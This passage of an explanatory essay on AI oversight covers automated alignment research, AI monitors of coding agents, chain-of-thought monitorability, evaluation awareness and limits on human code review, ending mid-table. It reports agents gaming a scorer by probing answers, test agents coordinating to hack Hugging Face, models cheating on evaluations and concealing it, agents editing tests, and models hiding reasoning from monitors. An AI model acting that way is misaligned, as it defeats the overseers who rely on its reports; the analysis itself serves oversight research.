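Anthropic tested whether AI could do some of this research itself, using a problem with an automatic score (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). The problem was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI smarter than they are. The score measures how much of the gap between the two models the training recovers. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if trained on the true answers, then a strong model that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

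Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, each in its own workspace, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy started with a different, vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the copies soon converged on similar ideas and scored much lower, though still almost three times as high as the researchers.

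The comparison favours the agents in several ways. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time, and these two were adjusting existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit results for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that some agents ran the same method with many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others changed their answer to a single question and resubmitted, so the change in score revealed the correct answer. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which worked, without using the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

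Results on new tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human result. Another strong method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain of half a point was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues' technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The production test therefore didn't cover the method that reached 0.97. Its failure is weak evidence against automated research in general, but it does show that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a useful method for large ones.

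*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up in August 2026, had stronger safeguards. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. The agents never saw the test questions, and an AI monitor read their code before it ran. The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on a test that the agents knew nothing about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of about 1,600 records of the agents' work in which monitoring found cheating.

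The agents again did better than people. On deception, their methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers. But according to Anthropic, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, and the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

This time the agents also had some success with a production model. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. The improved model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This gives some hope that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, at least for problems that already have good tests.

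Someone still has to design the tests, though, and Cotton-Barratt argues that AI may be slower to take over that part. Chen and colleagues chose these ten problems partly because fixes could be tested against an objective benchmark instead of judged by a fallible person. Anthropic expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to evaluating them. Its researchers can still understand the agents' methods, but they warn that later methods may be much harder to verify. An AI that produces 150 methods in two days gives people more to judge, so progress by automated researchers increases the need for good oversight assistants.

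### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would measure how many of an AI's mistakes people catch. Researchers would hide known errors in the kind of work that developers need to check, such as a week of an agent's experiments, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. They would then compare four groups: people alone, people with quoted evidence, people with a critic, and the AI checker alone. They would also record each group's time and false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. To tell a catch rate of 37% from one of 47% with reasonable confidence, researchers would need each group to judge a little under 400 separate errors.

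Studies should include some untrustworthy assistants, because an assistant from the same model as the AI under review may share that AI's blind spots or deliberately omit a fault. Researchers could secretly instruct a few assistants to hide certain errors and see whether people still find them. They could also include tasks that no benchmark can score immediately, such as predicting whether a safety method will still work on the next model, and grade the answers once that model exists.

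The experiment would have to run again for each new generation of models, with reviewers who have months of practice, because DeepMind's assistants stopped helping after a few rounds. Repeating it would also show whether the reviewers were losing their ability to find errors. An outside evaluator could run it at a developer by slipping the errors into the ordinary review queue, so reviewers worked under their usual deadlines.

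If people with AI assistants keep catching more errors than either people or AI alone as the models improve, oversight has a good chance of keeping up. If the AI alone does as well as the team, accuracy is no longer a reason to keep people in routine checking. The case for keeping them would then depend on whether anyone can trust the AI checker. Its score on planted errors can't fully establish that, because an untrustworthy checker could also catch them to pass the test.

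## Whether AI monitors can be relied on to watch AI agents

An AI assistant helps a person who is already looking at a piece of work. But nobody at a large AI developer looks at most of what its agents do, so an AI monitor reads the records and picks out the few cases a person should see. If the monitor misses a serious case, probably nobody will notice. It can miss one because it never received the record or because the record doesn't reveal what went wrong. Even a correct warning does no good if people act on it too late.

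The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines a system's monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability therefore depends on the agent as well as the monitor, so the same monitor may do well with one model and badly with its successor.

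### How OpenAI monitors its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it watches the coding agents its staff use. The monitor is one of the company's most capable models, which at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking. After an agent has acted, the monitor reads the whole session, including what the agent saw, which tools it used and its chain of thought. It then rates the severity of any misbehaviour, and OpenAI sends the more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

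Suppose an engineer asks an agent to share a test report with a colleague, but the agent can't open the company's file server, so it uploads the report to a public website and reports that the job is done. A monitor that reads only the final message would find nothing wrong, but one that reads the whole session can see the failed attempt, the upload, and the reasoning in which the agent decided that any working link would do. This example is hypothetical, but OpenAI's monitor did catch agents trying to upload files to the public internet.

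IT Brief UK reports that the system monitored tens of millions of sessions in its first five months. No real session reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions, or fewer than one in 20,000, reached the moderate level, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. Many were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. In one case, an automated loop had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with commands addressed to whatever was asking. OpenAI thought this was closer to extreme confusion than to a serious attempt at manipulation. Overall, OpenAI found that agents are too eager to get around restrictions to finish a task, but it found no sabotage or scheming.

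The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with others they hadn't reported. This is useful evidence because their reports didn't depend on the monitor. If there were 30 reports and the monitor caught them all, it probably misses fewer than 10% of cases of that kind. But employees report only what they notice, so the comparison doesn't measure how many cases both they and the monitor missed. For the same reason, a lack of top-level alerts could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor can't recognise scheming.

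Using the newest model as the monitor is risky because a model that had begun to scheme might not report a copy of itself. OpenAI therefore runs several monitors over each session, including older models. Older models are less capable but can still be useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, for cheating on coding tasks by reading o3-mini's reasoning.

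OpenAI's monitor reads sessions after the fact, whereas Anthropic's blocking monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, faster review could eventually allow OpenAI to check actions beforehand too. The delay matters because an agent can keep acting until someone stops it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), an essay for METR, links to OpenAI's account of an agent that contacted a chatbot outside the company. The monitor flagged the contact within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run did not end for another two and a half hours. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 900 more actions in that time.

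The March system covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but OpenAI's models also take many actions during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in which they can learn to cheat. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists this monitoring alongside tests of finished models, monitoring of internal use, and auditing agents that search for misbehaviour.

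### What happens where nobody is monitoring

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example of missing coverage. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to isolate them from one another. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI did not discover the break-in. According to Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, Hugging Face announced that unknown attackers with the capability of a government had hacked it, and the agents' reasoning then showed that OpenAI's models were responsible. Galetti's column is an opinion piece hostile to OpenAI, but other accounts also describe the logs as full of evidence. Rein observes that recent incidents of this kind left a great deal of evidence in reasoning,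 logs and other records, because current systems are still poor at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers.

So the evidence existed, but nobody read it in time. The 99.9% figure referred to the coding agents that staff use, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. A coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it leaves out. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports METR's later estimate that the monitoring could cover only 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. A monitor that reads 80% of the traffic and catches 90% of the misbehaviour in it would catch 72% of all misbehaviour if the misbehaviour is spread evenly, but only 45% if half of it happens in the traffic the monitor doesn't read.

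Some people think the incident has been exaggerated. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that there is reason for concern. This is a fair objection to claims about machine motives, but it matters less for monitoring, because Hugging Face needed protection whatever caused the agents to attack it.

Anthropic's coverage had a similar gap. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that a July search of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins by Claude but missed a fourth, from January. Staff found it in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, in a further set of transcripts in which Claude had had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for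 signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The wider search is good evidence that no similar break-in remained in those records. But Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, and found it only while preparing to show its records to outsiders. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company acknowledged in its share-sale filing that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

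Other safeguards can have the same kind of gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse in filters that Anthropic had introduced to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The filters were probably effective, but they weren't running for those chats.

Competition probably makes such gaps more common. OpenAI attributed most of the traffic it couldn't monitor in March to bespoke or local setups, which researchers build when they try something new. A company that hurries will build more of them, and someone has to connect each one to the monitor. That work doesn't make a model more capable, and customers would never know whether anyone had done it.

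Outside testers have also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

### Why written reasoning helps

A record of an agent's actions often does not show why it took them. Suppose an agent changes a test so that a program passes it. The agent may have corrected a faulty test, or it may have been unable to fix the program. The edited file is the same either way, but the chain of thought may contain a sentence such as "this is taking too long, so I will make the test accept anything". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

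Models write down their reasoning partly because they have to. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, does a limited amount of computing for each piece of text it produces. For a hard problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person needs paper to multiply 4,738 by 6,291. A monitor can read those results too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) adds that models have had difficulty leaving information out of this text even when researchers told them to.

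Training also affects whether a monitor can rely on a model's written reasoning. Pachocki explains that OpenAI rewards the outcome of the reasoning but tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, because showing it might have put the company under pressure to train the model to write something more presentable. Pachocki acknowledges that this approach protects only against misbehaviour that depends on written reasoning.

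In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), 41 researchers, including Pachocki, Irving and others from competing developers, called chain-of-thought monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for safety. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed ways to measure this effect. In one kind of test, researchers change a task, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint influenced the answer. Guan and colleagues warned that monitorability might not survive different training methods, different data or larger models.

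Even in ordinary use, AI monitors can miss cheating. In July 2026 UK AISI published a study in which five leading models each attempted cybersecurity tests 475 times. The models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI found the cases using an AI monitor and manual review, and it treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards they described it as wrong less than half the time.

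### Why it may help less in future

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading the chain of thought.

Reasoning now blends with communication. Early reasoning models reasoned in private and then gave an answer, but modern agents write to people, instruct other agents and call tools while they are still working out what to do. Developers have to supervise those messages because they want the agent to be polite and accurate, and the supervision affects how it reasons. OpenAI can no longer clearly separate out the text that training leaves alone.

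Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning. *CoT-Control*, a set of more than 13,000 tasks by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, measures how often a model can change what it writes while reasoning when told to. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that the 13 models in the original study managed this between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives later results for reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Korbak's observation that models struggle to leave things out is therefore much less true now than it was in 2025. However, the tests don't show how often a model would change its reasoning unprompted.

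Pachocki's remaining reason is that models have become much better at reasoning without writing anything down. UK AISI measured this with mathematics problems, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about six minutes. A monitor can read a model's reasoning only on tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing it down, and there are now fewer such tasks.

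These changes make a falling number of alerts hard to interpret. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may be better behaved, as Pachocki believes, or its reasoning may reveal less to a monitor. Both are probably true to some extent, and the number of flags alone is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

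Pachocki doesn't consider the problem insurmountable. He hopes researchers can work out how different training objectives interact and then train models whose reasoning stays readable. He also wants to combine reading the chain of thought with monitors that directly access the network's internal activity.

Competition could make matters worse. Some researchers are working on latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in internal states that people can't read. If this proved cheaper or more effective, a developer that adopted it would gain speed but lose the ability to monitor that reasoning, and its rivals and customers would notice only the speed. As in the two-company game, each company would do better to give up oversight, in this case readable reasoning. Galetti suspects that OpenAI has already moved in this direction with Astra to protect its shareholders, but he admits that the motive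 is speculation.

### The UK institute's two reports

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines more than chains of thought. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profit organisations and universities, and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. It concludes that present methods largely work but depend on features of today's AI systems that will probably not last, and that the substitutes aren't yet mature. The table summarises the report's account.

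| What people can examine | What it offers now | Why that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The most informative signal | Models may write less of their reasoning, or none |
| Actions alone | A minimum level of oversight where harm is obvious | Longer and harder tasks are more difficult to judge |
| Behaviour in tests | Audits of a model before release | Models recognise tests and behave differently |
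| Memories and messages between agents | Text that people can read | Developers may store memories in forms people can't read |
| Activity inside the network | Simple detectors in a few products | The more advanced methods are still experimental |
| Training models to be honest | Early results, such as models that confess | The honesty may not carry over to real use |

The experts disagreed about several of these, including whether latent reasoning will replace text and whether watching actions will be enough to prevent harm. The report summarises informed judgement, not measurements, but its main conclusion doesn't require any particular forecast to be right. If each of twenty independent changes had only a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 88%. One change alone would rarely disable every method, though, so it matters more in practice whether several happen close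 together. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that the pressures could compound, and that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the features that oversight depends on.

The estimates cover the period before AI research is fully automated. If AI is speeding up the research, that period is shorter and the substitutes have less time to mature. Taylor called the present state of oversight "Not great, not terrible" and thought researchers might be working on "easy-mode", as Leike had said of alignment.

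In December, UK AISI published an update based on its pre-release tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the features that make AI monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon remarked in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

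As with Astra, such suspicion weakens the evidence from a test, even if it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Suppose a model doesn't misbehave in any of 500 test runs. If it never suspected a test, researchers could be fairly confident that it misbehaves less than 0.6% of the time in such situations. But if in 96% of runs it wrote that it might be in a test, only 20 runs remain, and 20 runs without misbehaviour rule out only rates above about 14%. Even those 20 may be unreliable, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

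Earlier in 2026, UK AISI had run into this problem when testing whether models would sabotage safety research. Neither Anthropic's Mythos Preview nor its Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted, but the institute couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the tests. More realistic tests help. The institute built coding tests that somewhat older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, couldn't reliably tell from real work. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts but doesn't think realism is enough.

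This problem would be harder to see if models' reasoning were no longer readable. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that much of what researchers know about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, comes from reading models' reasoning. If a future model stopped writing down its suspicions that it was being tested, it might appear to have stopped having them.

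Poor tests make it more important to monitor real use. During limited internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI learned that the model could fail in ways that pre-release tests had missed. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

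A developer can argue that its models are safe because they don't want to cause a catastrophe, because they couldn't cause one, or because its safeguards would stop them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes all three arguments. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that severe misalignment is unlikely and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

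In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

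The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers couldn't inspect the monitoring system themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether a low risk comes from limited capabilities or from good monitoring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that monitoring would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If a later model is equally likely to be misaligned but has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 2.5% with the same monitoring. Monitoring would have to fail only 1% of the time to bring the risk back to 0.05%.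 A developer that relies on limited capabilities must therefore improve its monitoring before those limits disappear, and Anthropic's report lists a sudden change in capabilities as a possibility.

### What would settle the question

Developers could start by publishing how much of their agents' activity they monitor, with separate figures for staff use, training runs, evaluations, contractors and experimental setups. They should also say whether the monitor reads each record before or after the agent acts. With these figures, an outsider could have asked before July whether OpenAI was monitoring its cybersecurity tests.

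Outside evaluators could measure how much misbehaviour a monitor catches by placing known examples in the agents' ordinary work, without telling the team that runs the monitor, and counting how many it flags. If it flags all of 300 examples, it probably misses fewer than 1% of cases like them. The examples need to include subtle damage to research as well as obvious acts such as an upload to a public website, because a monitor that catches the obvious cases may still miss the subtle ones. The evaluators should repeat the measurement for every new model, since a monitor's results with one agent may not hold for the next.

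They should also run the monitor on the same cases with different information, giving it only the actions, then adding the chain of thought, and then adding signals from inside the network. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of cases from actions alone and 90% with the chain of thought. A fall from 90% to 70% with the next model would be a serious loss, even if the number of alerts in daily use stayed the same, but it would matter less if signals from inside the network brought the figure back to 90%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of internal access because models increasingly recognise tests that examine only their behaviour.

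A monitor's catch rate doesn't help anyone train a better model, unlike the details companies sometimes refuse to publish because they could help rivals move faster. But it might help someone misuse an agent, so developers could give detailed results to evaluators and publish only the totals.

A record of actual incidents would test whether these measurements predict how well monitors work in practice. For each serious incident, the developer would record who noticed it first, how long that took, and how much longer it took to stop the agent. If monitors find nearly all the incidents within minutes, and outsiders searching the same records find few more, a developer has good reason to rely on monitors for routine supervision. If victims, journalists or later searches keep finding incidents first, as happened at Hugging Face, a developer shouldn't use its monitoring to justify moving on to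 a more capable model.

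## How much people can still check when AI works faster than they do

An AI monitor can read everything that agents do, but a person still has to investigate the cases it flags and decide what to do about them. People read no faster than before, so human oversight depends on how many cases reach a person and how long each one takes.

### How many reviewers a developer needs

This example uses invented numbers. A developer's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day, and in 100 of them the agent does something bad enough that a person should stop it or repair the damage. A monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 bad sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flags are correct, because harmless sessions are so much more common. Reviewing the flags at 10 minutes each takes about 180 hours a day, or about 23 people working eight hours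 each.

Suppose the volume then grows eightfold, as code output per engineer did at Anthropic in two years, and bad sessions grow in proportion.

| | Flagged sessions a day | Share of flags that are bad | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million sessions | 1,090 | 8% | 23 |
| 8 million, same monitor | 8,720 | 8% | about 180 |
| 8 million, one eighth of the false alarm rate | 1,720 | 42% | about 36 |

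Even with the better monitor, the company needs more than 23 reviewers, because there are now 720 real cases to handle instead of 90. If it keeps its 23 reviewers and its old monitor, they have about 75 seconds per case. That is enough time to close a case but not to read a long session.

Adding people to review flagged sessions wouldn't help with the 10 bad sessions a day that the monitor misses. Random checks would hardly help either, because only about one in 100,000 unflagged sessions is bad, and finding one would take around 2,100 people a full day of reading. Random checks are useful only for common faults.

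A company can also have AI review the flags before people do. Anthropic's second monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and about 50 of them reach a person. At 10 minutes each, one reviewer can check those in about a day. So people can keep up with almost any volume if AI does enough of the sorting, but in this example they see only about one flag in 2,000, and their judgement helps only if the AI picks the right ones.

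### Code that nobody reads

The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from software. Traditionally, when a programmer submits a change, called a pull request, a colleague reads it before anyone merges it into the main program. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that this worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it. Anthropic reports that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about 1 billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

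Some people now merge more code than they could plausibly read carefully. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced developer working without AI. On a small but growing share of days, the estimates for one person's merged changes added up to more than 24 hours.

A lot of agent-written code gets no recorded human review. Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents, looked at 268 merged pull requests by agents in public projects that either belonged to an organisation or had at least 10 GitHub stars. Between mid-July and mid-August 2026, 54.5% had no human reviewer, compared with 44.3% of an earlier sample of 230 from May and early June. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, but the index was still adding agents, so the two samples may not be comparable.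 The share that people had reviewed also varied a lot between agents, at 79.5% for GitHub Copilot, 44.4% for Claude Code and 32% for Codex.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found a similar pattern in projects that accept changes from both people and agents. About 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, slightly more than for human-written ones. But 58% of those reviewed had been reviewed only by agents, so only about 30% of all agent-written pull requests had a recorded review by a person. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent. Both sets of figures may understate how much people check, since a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

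*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell steadily over the period it covered, though automated reviewers may account for some of the drop. Projects also seemed to choose which changes to review. Among those that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Osmani, however, advises reading changes to tests more carefully than the code, because an agent that breaks a program can alter the test so that the program still passes.

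Osmani also reports data from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams went from low to high use of AI, merges with no review rose by 31.3%, the median review took more than five times as long, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Teams with disciplined engineering practices fared no better than others. Osmani thinks merging unread code became normal because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone decided to stop reviewing. Faros sells tools in this market, as Osmani points out, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways.

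People who do review AI-written code seem to work harder on each change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

### Automated code review

Anthropic expects people to stop writing code once AI writes it equally well, and to review it instead. Human review is already a bottleneck there, and a version of Claude now reviews every proposed change before anyone merges it. Anthropic calculated that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

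That result is useful because those bugs had got past very good engineers. But two thirds would still have got through, and a test on known bugs doesn't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms in daily use. Osmani reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong, and that the tool raised the share of internal pull requests that received a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Automated review at Anthropic mostly added checks that people weren't doing, and people still decide what to merge. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), the company's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any.

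A single AI reviewer isn't enough to check code. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four commercial AI reviewers on the same 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one reviewer. Some of those flags were probably false alarms, but the result suggests that each tool misses much of what the others find. Osmani recommends combining tools that work differently, because a writer, a reviewer and a judge from the same model family may miss the same problems.

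People can sometimes check results instead of reading code. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Without reading all 800, people can tell from the error count that the fixes worked, but not whether one of them introduced a different fault.

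### How users supervise their own agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, which by default asks permission before each action. New users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (each a stretch of work by Claude), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when necessary.

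This may be right, but the number of interruptions is a weak measure of oversight. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32%). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. A rising rate may therefore largely reflect people steering the agent towards what they want rather than catching dangerous actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* took the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

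People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic advises governments against requiring approval of every action, arguing that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary, so the rule would slow them down without necessarily making anything safer. The advice suits a company that sells agents, but it is supported by Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. An approval rule would therefore direct most of people's attention to actions that someone could undo.

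### Staying alert when the AI is nearly always right

Automation bias can be severe. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Reviewers like these add very little because they miss most of the AI's mistakes.

Reviewers also have less reason to look carefully as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*. As an invented example, suppose that checking a case takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and catches 90% of errors. The employer can't see whether anyone checked, so it pays a bonus whenever the finished work is correct. If the AI is wrong in a share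 p of cases, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by only 0.9p. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least $1 ÷ (0.9p), which rises as p falls.

| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | $11 |
| 1% | $111 |
| 0.1% | $1,111 |

The employer also pays the bonus on almost every case, because almost every case is correct whether or not anyone checked it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of getting people to make any effort rises without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers may misjudge how capable the AI is, which also changes how hard they try.

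Bastani and Cachon think a rational company may respond by limiting its use of AI, by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. A company in a race will find it hard to accept limited use or lower reliability. They also recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which work to check.

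An employer can avoid the paradox by paying reviewers to catch planted errors instead of paying them for accuracy. If it plants errors in 5% of cases and pays $23 for each one caught, checking earns the reviewer just over $1 a case on average, and costs the employer about the same, however rarely the AI makes mistakes. This works only if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones. Real reviewers also care about their reputation and about avoiding blame, so the problem is probably less extreme than the table suggests.

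### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The best-known evidence that working with AI erodes skill comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that detects possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

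The study has weaknesses. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods or report how long the doctors spent looking, and the two groups differed somewhat. The average number of adenomas per examination didn't change significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI detector, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

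| | Before | With AI | After |
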